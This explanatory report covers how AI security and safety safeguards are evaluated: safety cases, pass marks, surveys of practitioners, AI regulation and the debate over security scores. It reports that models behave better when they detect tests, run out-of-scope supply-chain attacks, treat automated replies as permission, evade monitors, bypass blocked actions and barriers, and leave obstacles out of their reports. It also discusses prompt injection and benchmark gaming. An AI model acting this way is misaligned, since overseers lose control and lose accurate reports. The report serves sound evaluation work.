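A model may also behave better because it detects a test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In one Apollo test, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, Apollo considers such low rates weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, because Astra often noticed the test and Apollo had only three days. By the earlier calculation, 17 failures in 10,000 would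 easily support a limit of 0.3%, but the calculation holds only if the model behaves the same way when it does not detect a test.

The usual remedy is to keep tests away from training. OpenAI built some of its tests only after it finished training Astra. Clymer and colleagues would let developers train on the red team's requests only through the ordinary process for fixing jailbreaks found in use, because the safeguards could otherwise overfit to that team's habits. Once the mail company has used the messages its assistant fails on to improve it, the company will likewise need new messages to test whether the improvement worked.

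### Safeguard evaluation and the safety case

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* puts the work in order. AISI wrote the principles in 2025 for developers who need to stop people from misusing a model, and they have five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** Say what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must withstand, and what the developer is assuming.
2. **Describe the safeguards.** These include controls on who can use the system, controls on what those users can get from it, and the maintenance that keeps both effective.
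3. **Document the evidence.** Use red teams, fixed tests and automated attacks, and have outsiders either collect the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were good enough at release.
5. **Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.** Write down the justification and let outsiders criticise it.

The principles do not specify a pass mark. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes choosing metrics and thresholds as a remaining challenge, and offers the paper by Clymer and colleagues as one way to address it.

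That paper presents its justification as a safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case breaks a broad claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence. The main claim in the example is that the AI assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a threshold T. Three smaller claims support it:

- The assistant can add to this risk only by helping novices in one particular way.
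- As long as the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk from that route stays below T.
- The safeguards will stay in place and keep working.

Most of the detail is under the second claim. The developer has to show, for instance, that the test requests resemble what novices would ask and that its red team is more skilled than they are. The developer also promises to correct the system within a month if its forecasts show the risk rising towards T. To check whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. Under their example assumptions, the risk took three months to cross T, because each novice needs a long time to do harm.

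Many branches of the argument end in "expert assessment", including the estimates of how many people would try and how much damage they would do. Clymer and colleagues call the risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They could make every estimate more cautious, but warn that too much caution would raise false alarms and burden developers needlessly. The format lets a critic find the estimate on which the conclusion depends, though it can't make that estimate more reliable.

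The month's grace would not work for the mail company, because a hijacked assistant can send out an invoice within seconds. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their method is hard to apply where a few requests can do serious harm. The company needs controls that act immediately, such as its block on new addresses. Its own safety case could be much shorter:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Claim | An outside sender who knows the defences reaches at most 1% of goals within 50 attempts |
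| Argument | The tested goals cover what attackers want; the testers are at least as capable as likely attackers; employees use the same version that the testers attacked |
| Evidence | No success on 300 varied goals with 50 attempts each; no hijack in 200 hours of expert testing; people checked a sample of the judge's decisions |
| Conditions that reopen it | The supplier changes the model; the assistant gains a new tool; someone publishes an attack on the same model; the company sees more than 40 attackers in a year |

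Each condition corresponds to an assumption. For example, the 1% limit is based partly on a guess of 40 attackers, so if that guess is wrong, the limit is no longer justified.

### Release decisions in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and for telling users what it had done. Rai gives no score or pass mark.

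OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, that November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to OpenAI's summary, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the commentator thezvi, the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because it reported poorly to users. GPT-6.2 Astra may still have been much better at this than GPT-6.1, but without a number, outsiders can't tell whether it met the original pass mark or OpenAI lowered it.

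The evidence on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, is harder to interpret. AISI gave models difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people build on. These attacks were outside the scope of the tasks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. OpenAI's own tests of whether models respect limits ranked Astra and Sol the other way round:

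| Test, without the safeguards used in the product | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: completes an out-of-scope supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |
| OpenAI: attacks a planted target outside its task | 0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI: retries or bypasses an action that a monitor has blocked | 0% | 5% |
| OpenAI: works around a warning or access barrier | 19% | 64% |

A developer who measured "stays within scope" with only one of these tests could have judged either model safer, depending on the test. OpenAI warns that the 0% on planted targets is limited evidence, because the test involved only two planted services during unusually hard tasks. AISI's result is also limited, since Astra may have acted differently because it suspected a simulation.

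Astra misbehaved much less often when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. In earlier AISI results included in OpenAI's card, the rate fell from 60 of 499 runs (12%) to 2 of 500, which supports a limit of about 1.3%. (The 12% and the later 29.2% may measure different events, so they don't show that the model got worse.) In AISI's tests, Astra also often asked for permission, received an automated reply telling it to use its judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. A requirement to stay within scope should therefore specify how clearly the user has stated the scope and what the model must do if nobody answers its question.

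OpenAI knew about the 12% result when it released Astra, and relied on other safeguards to block such attacks. That decision could be sound. If the safeguards missed one attack in 100, regardless of how the model attacked, attacks would get through in about 0.3% of runs instead of 29.2%. But a model able to plan the attack may also be better at avoiding detection. AISI warned that sandboxing and monitoring could become less reliable as models improve, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to. Only testing the model and safeguards together can establish how often attacks would get through.

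Some of the criteria were public before the release. OpenAI's published framework defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level. Acting on a risk that the evidence can't exclude follows the same logic as using the upper bound on the failure rate, instead of the observed rate of zero, when a test finds no failures.

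The conditions for release were less precise. In a post before the launch, OpenAI required safeguards that would robustly prevent certain kinds of misuse. Nobody could tell from this whether out-of-scope attacks in 12% of simulated runs were too many. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* recommends specific, quantitative thresholds with third-party review. Such thresholds matter more as governments come to rely on companies' promises. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed these frameworks against 65 criteria and note that emerging legislation increasingly treats such documents as a way to hold companies to account.

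To discourage developers from optimising for a threshold, it is better to publish the threshold and keep the test cases secret than to withhold the threshold itself. techUK (2024), a trade association, reports that AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

### Retesting and the remaining risk

A pass applies only to the version tested, with the tools and instructions it had at the time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes regression testing, in which the company tries jailbreaks from earlier rounds on a new model to check that old weaknesses haven't returned. Regression testing showed that GPT-6.2 Astra resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and OpenAI responded by changing which high-risk requests the model refuses. Such a change can also affect harmless requests, so a developer who fixes one failure should repeat the tests for usefulness and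 false refusals as well.

New evidence about attackers can justify revisiting a decision even if the system hasn't changed. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts. Although the sample is small, it supports a true success rate of at least 78% on this network. The median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

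The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration mistake gave the model a better starting position than intended. The NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it told organisations to revisit their risk assessments and to treat any analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date. The mail company would need to review its estimates of how many attackers it faces and how much an attacker can achieve with a week's work.

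An assistant that meets the 1% limit could still be hijacked 0.4 times a year, so a manager who answers for the loss, such as the finance director, should decide whether to accept the remaining risk. The supplier doesn't know what a stolen invoice would cost the company, and the team that built the assistant wants to see it in use. AISI can't make the decision for the company either, and techUK notes that the institute doesn't intend its evaluations as stamps of "safe" or "unsafe". The approval should list the assumptions behind it and have an expiry date. The finance director can accept a loss of the company's money, but employees whose private letters might leak haven't agreed to the risk, and the law may limit what the company can accept on their behalf.

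If the company can afford to test only 100 goals and the assistant withstands every attack, the result supports a limit of 3% per attacker, or up to $60,000 a year instead of $20,000. The finance director could accept the higher figure, pay to test another 200 goals, or require employees to approve each message before the assistant sends it.

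## What practitioners, standards and laws ask for, and whether security can be measured

By now the mail company has written its requirements, tested them and asked its finance director to accept the remaining risk. Surveys suggest few organisations get this far, and laws and official standards give them little help with the numbers. Some security engineers also doubt that a test score can show whether an AI system is secure.

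### Early surveys

For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations about attacks on their machine-learning systems. At each one they spoke to a developer who built models and to the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, none was a startup, and about a third were cybersecurity companies.

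All 28 organizations said that the security of AI systems mattered to their business, but only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and only six were ready to assign staff to the problem. Of the 25 that gave a satisfactory answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure these systems. One analyst worried more about malware and targeted phishing, and thought attacks on models looked "futuristic".

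The interviewers also had each organisation choose the one attack that would affect it most:

| Attack | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Poisoning | 10 |
| Model stealing | 6 |
| Reconstructing training data from the model | 4 |
| Backdoor | 4 |
| Membership inference | 3 |
| Evasion | 2 |

The answers add up to 29, so there is a small counting error. Only two organisations chose evasion, although researchers have developed more detailed measures for it than for most other attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest that poisoning came first because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users and was posting abuse within 24 hours.

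Many of the organisations relied on someone else for protection. Ten rented machine learning as a cloud service, sixteen used existing software frameworks, and only two built their systems from scratch. Because large companies had published the frameworks, security analysts often assumed that they had already withstood attacks. The mail company would make the same mistake if it assumed that its supplier had tested the assistant against instructions a fraudster might plant in an invoice.

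One engineer wanted something close to an acceptance criterion. The engineer didn't expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know a system's expected performance, how confident to be in that figure, and the worst possible outcome.

Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021), in *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, ran an online survey of people who build models. Later studies report that it found low awareness of security, but they differ on the number of participants. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) gives 72, while *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) gives 83. The 2022 paper, which surveyed 139 practitioners, also cites 15 interviews that found evidence of rudimentary attacks on AI systems in use. This fits the view of Apruzzese and colleagues that real attackers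 mostly use simple methods.

These surveys predate the spread of language-model assistants, so they are better as history than as a guide to current practice.

### Practitioners in 2026

Kakkad and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals, recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni message board, so some of the answers may be about three years older than the paper. Five of the 12 had come across security vulnerabilities in their machine-learning projects. About two thirds thought adopting security practices would affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or general performance.

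The respondents considered leaked information and tampering the most serious of the six threats in Microsoft's STRIDE list. They were least concerned about denial of service and elevation of privilege. That ranking would be a poor guide for an assistant that can send email, because a planted instruction is an attempt at elevation of privilege.

Kakkad and colleagues also report that concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. This conclusion rests on six tests on data from 12 people. The two tests for security gave p-values of 0.017 and 0.035, and the two for machine learning gave 0.101 and 0.056. A common correction for running six tests requires a p-value below about 0.008, and only one result, for a background in privacy, meets it. The conclusion is plausible, but this survey is too small to establish it.

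In a second study, 15 students tried two security puzzles. In one, they had to poison the training data of a bakery's chatbot until it misclassified a cookie. Afterwards, more of them saw a connection between machine learning and security. The study did not test whether they would build more secure systems.

Owotogbe and colleagues ran a much larger survey. They reviewed 74 studies and extracted 43 requirements for auditing the robustness of AI systems. They define an audit as judging whether the available evidence supports a specific claim, so testing is only one part of it. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated each requirement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Of the practitioners, 73 had tested robustness, 54 had selected or defined a robustness metric, and 29 had monitored a system's robustness after deployment.

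These are nine of the 43 results:

| An audit should... | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Be compatible with the system's infrastructure | 88.3% | 3.9% |
| Check the quality of the data | 87.5% | 4.7% |
| Document risks, evidence and conclusions | 86.7% | 6.3% |
| Repeat the assessment continuously or when something changes | 83.6% | 7.8% |
| Use standardised metrics | 82.8% | 10.9% |
| Stress-test the model | 81.3% | 6.3% |
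| Include an independent review | 75.8% | 3.9% |
| Apply defences during training | 73.4% | 5.5% |
| Involve people according to their exposure to the risk | 71.9% | 8.6% |

Practitioners agreed with every requirement, but this is weak evidence of their priorities because nobody had to say which requirements they would drop if money ran short. Kumar and colleagues learned more about priorities by allowing each organisation only one answer. The most popular requirement also had only 21 more supporters than the least popular, so the order of those in between means little.

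Of the 128, 14 opposed standardised metrics, more than opposed any other requirement. In written comments, several people supported common terms and reporting rules but objected to using the same tools and methods for every system. One warned against burdening low-risk systems, and another doubted that every minor change should trigger a new assessment.

Defences during training may have scored low because the item that people rated described auditors *applying* the defences, which is a developer's job. One respondent complained of "a conflation of auditing with engineering". In the full wording of the requirement, auditors instead assess whether the defences work.

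Two respondents pointed out that the list left out components from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. Auditors must identify the outside models, data and services a system depends on, and state how limited access to them weakens the audit's conclusion. This may be the most useful item on the list for the mail company. Its auditors could examine the filter thoroughly, but they would have to report that nobody at the company had seen the training data for the supplier's language model.

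The sample doesn't represent experienced auditors. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people through GitHub and LinkedIn, received 143 responses and excluded 15. More than half the remaining respondents were aged 18 to 24, and about four fifths had a few months to three years of experience assessing robustness. The researchers accept that agreement doesn't show that following the requirements improves audits.

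Comparing the two larger studies doesn't measure progress since 2020. Kumar and colleagues asked organisations what they did, whereas Owotogbe and colleagues sought out people with relevant experience and asked what audits should do.

### What laws and standards require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act is the most important legal text here. It applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. As Owotogbe and colleagues summarise it, these systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects. The article lists attacks that suppliers must address where appropriate, including poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality, but sets no maximum success rate for any of them.

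Suppliers must declare their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity they tested the system for. Suppliers therefore need some measure of security, but can largely choose which one.

The penalties are more exact than the requirement. A supplier that breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million, or up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million.

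These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The mail company's filter and assistant would probably not count as high-risk, though the assistant could if managers used it to rank job applications.

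European standards are supposed to make "appropriate" more concrete. A supplier that follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has recognised, is presumed to comply with the part of the law the standard covers. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting one on cybersecurity for AI systems, prEN 18282. Until such standards are final, a supplier has to defend its own interpretation.

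In January 2025 the British government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of data and models. Under the code, developers should test every system for security before release, and those who deploy it should test it too, preferably with independent testers. A companion guide suggests ways to meet each provision. ETSI, another European standards body, adopted the same 13 principles in its specification TS 104 223 and later in a European standard, EN 304 223. The NCSC's principles, described earlier, are similar.

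NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary and treats security and resilience as features of trustworthy AI. Organisations that follow it choose metrics for their most significant risks and document the risks they cannot measure. In December 2025, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI.

| Text | Legal force | Number | Test | Process |
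|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding for high-risk systems | None | Left to the supplier | Measures against listed attacks |
| UK code and guide | Voluntary | None | Security tests before release, by any suitable method | 13 principles |
| ETSI TS 104 223 and EN 304 223 | Voluntary | None | As in the UK code | As in the UK code |
| NIST's AI framework | Voluntary | None | The organisation chooses its metrics | Govern, map, measure and manage risks |

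The mail company could not learn from any of these texts whether to allow attackers to reach 1% or 10% of their goals. That is reasonable, because the right limit, like the right epsilon, depends on the use.

Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that standards bodies set common rules for supporting a claim, such as the minimum evidence, the auditor's access and when to reassess, rather than prescribe a single test, metric or threshold. Leaving the threshold open makes sense, but leaving the test open makes less sense, as the conflicting results for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards showed. A standard could fix the attacks, the number of attempts and the model's settings so that buyers could compare suppliers, and still let each buyer choose a threshold.

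### The case against a security meter

The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a US research group, thinks the search for such scores is misguided. BIML's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) argues that getting the highest possible score on a security benchmark would not make an AI system secure, and gives several reasons.

The first concerns benchmarks in general, which BIML considers fundamentally broken. It argues that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, because the questions end up in training data, and that benchmarks tend to measure narrow performance instead of real capability. BIML cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents could be exploited for nearly perfect scores without completing a single task.

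Security is harder to measure than capability because it emerges from how the parts of a system work together, so inspecting one part is not enough. For example, the mail assistant could resist nearly every planted instruction in a test but still leak invoices because an administrator gave it access to the wrong folder. BIML adds that a model that performs well on security tasks is not necessarily secure. A language model may be excellent at finding flaws in other people's software and still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

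BIML also thinks AI security is where software security was in 1998, because most people in the field talk about prompt injection and red teams. At that time, the software industry concentrated on buffer overflows, a common programming error, and on penetration testing, in which hired attackers try to break into a finished product. Over the following decades, engineers moved on to analysing source code, then to looking for risks in a system's design, and eventually to standards for the whole development process.

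Its alternative is assurance, which means showing that developers have followed good practices for finding and managing risks. It particularly recommends "cleaning up our WHAT piles". A WHAT pile is the huge set of training data that developers use when they can't write explicit rules for a task, according to BIML's co-founder Gary McGraw, quoted by the security news site Dark Reading. Developers still don't know how the trained model works, so McGraw thinks they should learn as much as they can about where the data came from.

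BIML's example of process-based assurance is the Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM. McGraw, in *BSIMM*, describes it as a study of what existing software security programmes at many organisations have in common and where they differ. McGraw and two colleagues published the first edition in 2009. Black Duck, the software security company that now runs it, says every activity is in the model because several organisations perform it. A company can use the model to compare itself with others, look for gaps and track its progress.

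The security expert Bruce Schneier called BIML's paper a "good report" in *On AI Security* (2026), but his post consists almost entirely of the paper's summary, so it adds no new evidence. The abstract of McGraw's talk at Purdue University in November 2026 repeats the argument. McGraw has long experience of the history he describes, but as a co-author of the original BSIMM he also has an interest in its reputation.

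### What tests can measure

BIML is right that security as a whole can't be measured. The mail company's four requirements involve different attackers, harms and units, so there is no natural way to add a 2% chance of leaking a letter to a 5% chance of poisoning a filter. But BIML goes too far when it claims that benchmarks don't work for measuring AI capabilities at all.

A property can belong to a whole system and still be measurable. A car's stopping distance depends on its brakes, tyres, weight and electronics, so it can't be worked out from the brake pads alone. Engineers measure it by driving the car and braking. The mail company can similarly send test messages through the complete system and count how many phishing messages reach an inbox. Testing the complete system would also catch the administrator's mistake with the folder if the testers tried to make the assistant leak invoices.

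The comparison fails in one important way, because an attacker, unlike a wet road, studies the system and looks for ways to make it fail. A security test covers only the attackers who took part, so it can show that a system is insecure much more convincingly than it can show that one is secure. If testers reach 40 of 100 goals, and people have confirmed the successes, the assistant has failed a 1% limit no matter what other attacks exist. If they reach none, an attacker with a new idea may still succeed.

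Some measures avoid this weakness. The guarantees of differential privacy and randomised smoothing don't depend on which attacks the testers tried. The filter's false positive rate on ordinary mail doesn't involve an attacker, so the company can estimate it by sampling that mail. Each of these covers only a narrow claim, which is acceptable because security requirements are supposed to be specific.

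The Berkeley result shows that a high score can be worthless, but it doesn't rule out better tests. An agent that gets full marks without doing the task has exploited the scoring program. Developers can check the actual outcome, keep the test cases secret and have people review a sample of successes. They can also correct for a judge's mistakes, as Chouldechova and colleagues do, or invite outsiders to find better attacks, as RobustBench does.

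Each of these repairs has drawbacks. Outsiders can't check a secret test, human reviewers are expensive, and an open invitation reveals only the weaknesses that people look for. None of them can prove that a system with a clean result will withstand future attackers. That supports BIML's case for additional assurance, but it doesn't justify giving up on measurement.

### Evidence that a process works

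The best evidence for BIML's approach is the history of Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle, a set of practices for writing secure software. In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through Microsoft's web server software by exploiting a single-line error. Kumar and colleagues write that in January 2002 Microsoft stopped developing new software for two months while its programmers and security experts fixed known flaws together. The company turned what they learned into a regular process.

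The number of reported vulnerabilities then fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between SQL Server 2000 and 2005, two versions of Microsoft's database software. These reductions are large, though uneven, and the process did not depend on a single security score. But the figures come from Microsoft and compare different products in different years. The new versions may have improved for other reasons, and the number of reported vulnerabilities also depends on how hard people look for them.

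A bigger problem for BIML is that this evidence for a process is itself a measurement of outcomes. Without the counts, Microsoft would know that its programmers had followed the new rules but not whether customers were any safer. A process for AI needs the same kind of check. The mail company could have independent testers attack its assistant for 200 hours before it adopts a new development process and 200 hours after. It would have to use testers of similar skill and allow for new attack methods, so the comparison would be rough, but the company would learn even less from a list of completed activities.

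BSIMM has a related problem. It includes an activity because several organisations do it, but organisations can share bad habits. When Kumar and colleagues interviewed 25 organisations, 22 lacked tools to secure their machine-learning systems, so a company that matched its peers would have been doing very little.

Black Duck promotes BSIMM as a basis for a plan grounded in "what works in practice". BSIMM's counts show what people do, but they don't show whether it works. McGraw more carefully describes BSIMM as a reflection of software security, not a how-to guide or a prescription for everyone.

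People can also follow a process without serving its purpose, just as they can optimise a score. One practitioner who answered Owotogbe and colleagues warned of "rubber-stamping" in human oversight of a system. A manager at the mail company might approve 50 changes to the training data in five minutes, which would satisfy the rule requiring a second person's approval without protecting anything. The company could test for this by including a few changes that the manager should reject.

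Even so, process can do things that tests of a finished model can't. Provenance records make it harder to plant a backdoor that no test would find, and a procedure for withdrawing the assistant quickly helps against attacks nobody anticipated. Threat modelling also helps testers decide where to look, as it did with the report button.

A safety case can include both kinds of evidence. For the poisoning requirement, trial retrainings could show how many false reports it takes to corrupt the filter, and access records could show that no outsider controls that many accounts. Both are needed because an attacker could still corrupt the filter if accounts were easy to steal or if a single account could do the damage.

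### Composite scores and letter grades

Composite scores are the closest thing to the meter that BIML rejects. Security engineers already use one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, to rate the severity of individual known flaws from 0 to 10. A flaw in Internet Explorer that let attackers run their own code on a victim's computer scored 7.5. The score helps a company decide which flaw to fix first, but it doesn't measure the security of the whole browser, which may have other flaws. Kumar and colleagues wanted a similar system for tracking and scoring flaws in machine-learning systems.

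Scoring a whole AI model is more ambitious. F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a company that sells security products, publishes a monthly security score called CASI. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 and Grok 4.3 scored 16.25. The open model GLM-5.2 came within a few points of Claude Opus 4.8 on capability but scored only 46.58 for security. F5 concludes that capability is converging across suppliers and security is not, but a single month's scores can't show convergence, and the two scales have different units. GLM-5.2 is still an example of a capable model with a poor security score.

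The large differences are probably meaningful. In FAR.AI's test, too, a Grok model was the cheapest to jailbreak, and when different tests agree, it is less likely that one of them is broken. Small differences may not be meaningful. If the score were the share of independent attacks that a model resisted, F5 would need more than six million attacks on Claude Sonnet 5 before the second decimal place meant much.

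A composite score also depends on weights that somebody has to choose. Suppose assistant A scores 90 for resisting planted instructions and 60 for protecting training data, while assistant B scores 70 and 85. With equal weights, B wins by 77.5 to 75. If resisting planted instructions gets 60% of the weight, A wins by 78 to 76. The ranking changes when that weight passes about 56%, even though neither assistant's security has changed.

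The right weights depend on the buyer. A company that does not fine-tune its assistant has no private training mail for it to leak, and should prefer A. One that fine-tunes on personnel files but never lets the assistant send anything might prefer B. Whoever publishes a score can't know which kind of company will read it, and should therefore publish the separate results as well.

Letter grades, such as those in the MLCommons safety benchmark, discard still more information. If a scheme awarded an A to any model that resists at least 90% of attacks, one model with an A might let through 10% of attacks and another 0.1%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would almost certainly beat the first model but would have a 5% chance against the second.

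Near the boundary, the grade depends partly on luck. A model that really resists 91% of attacks has about a one-in-five chance of scoring below 90%, and so getting a B, in a test with 500 independent attacks. A buyer could easily take the difference between an A and a B more seriously than a one-point difference in the score.

A grade can still be useful if it depends on the weakest result instead of the average. A publisher could set separate limits for planted instructions, leaked data and jailbreaks, and give an A only to models that meet all three. The grade would have a definite meaning if the publisher also stated what attacker and how many attempts each limit covers. It would be more like a certificate for a particular use than a measure of general security.

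A published score is most useful to the mail company at the start, when the company has twenty possible models and time to test three. It could reasonably drop a model that scored 16 out of 100, because any sensible change to the score's weights would probably leave that model near the bottom. A model that scored 93 would be worth testing with the company's own mail and tools, and with testers who know the company's defences.
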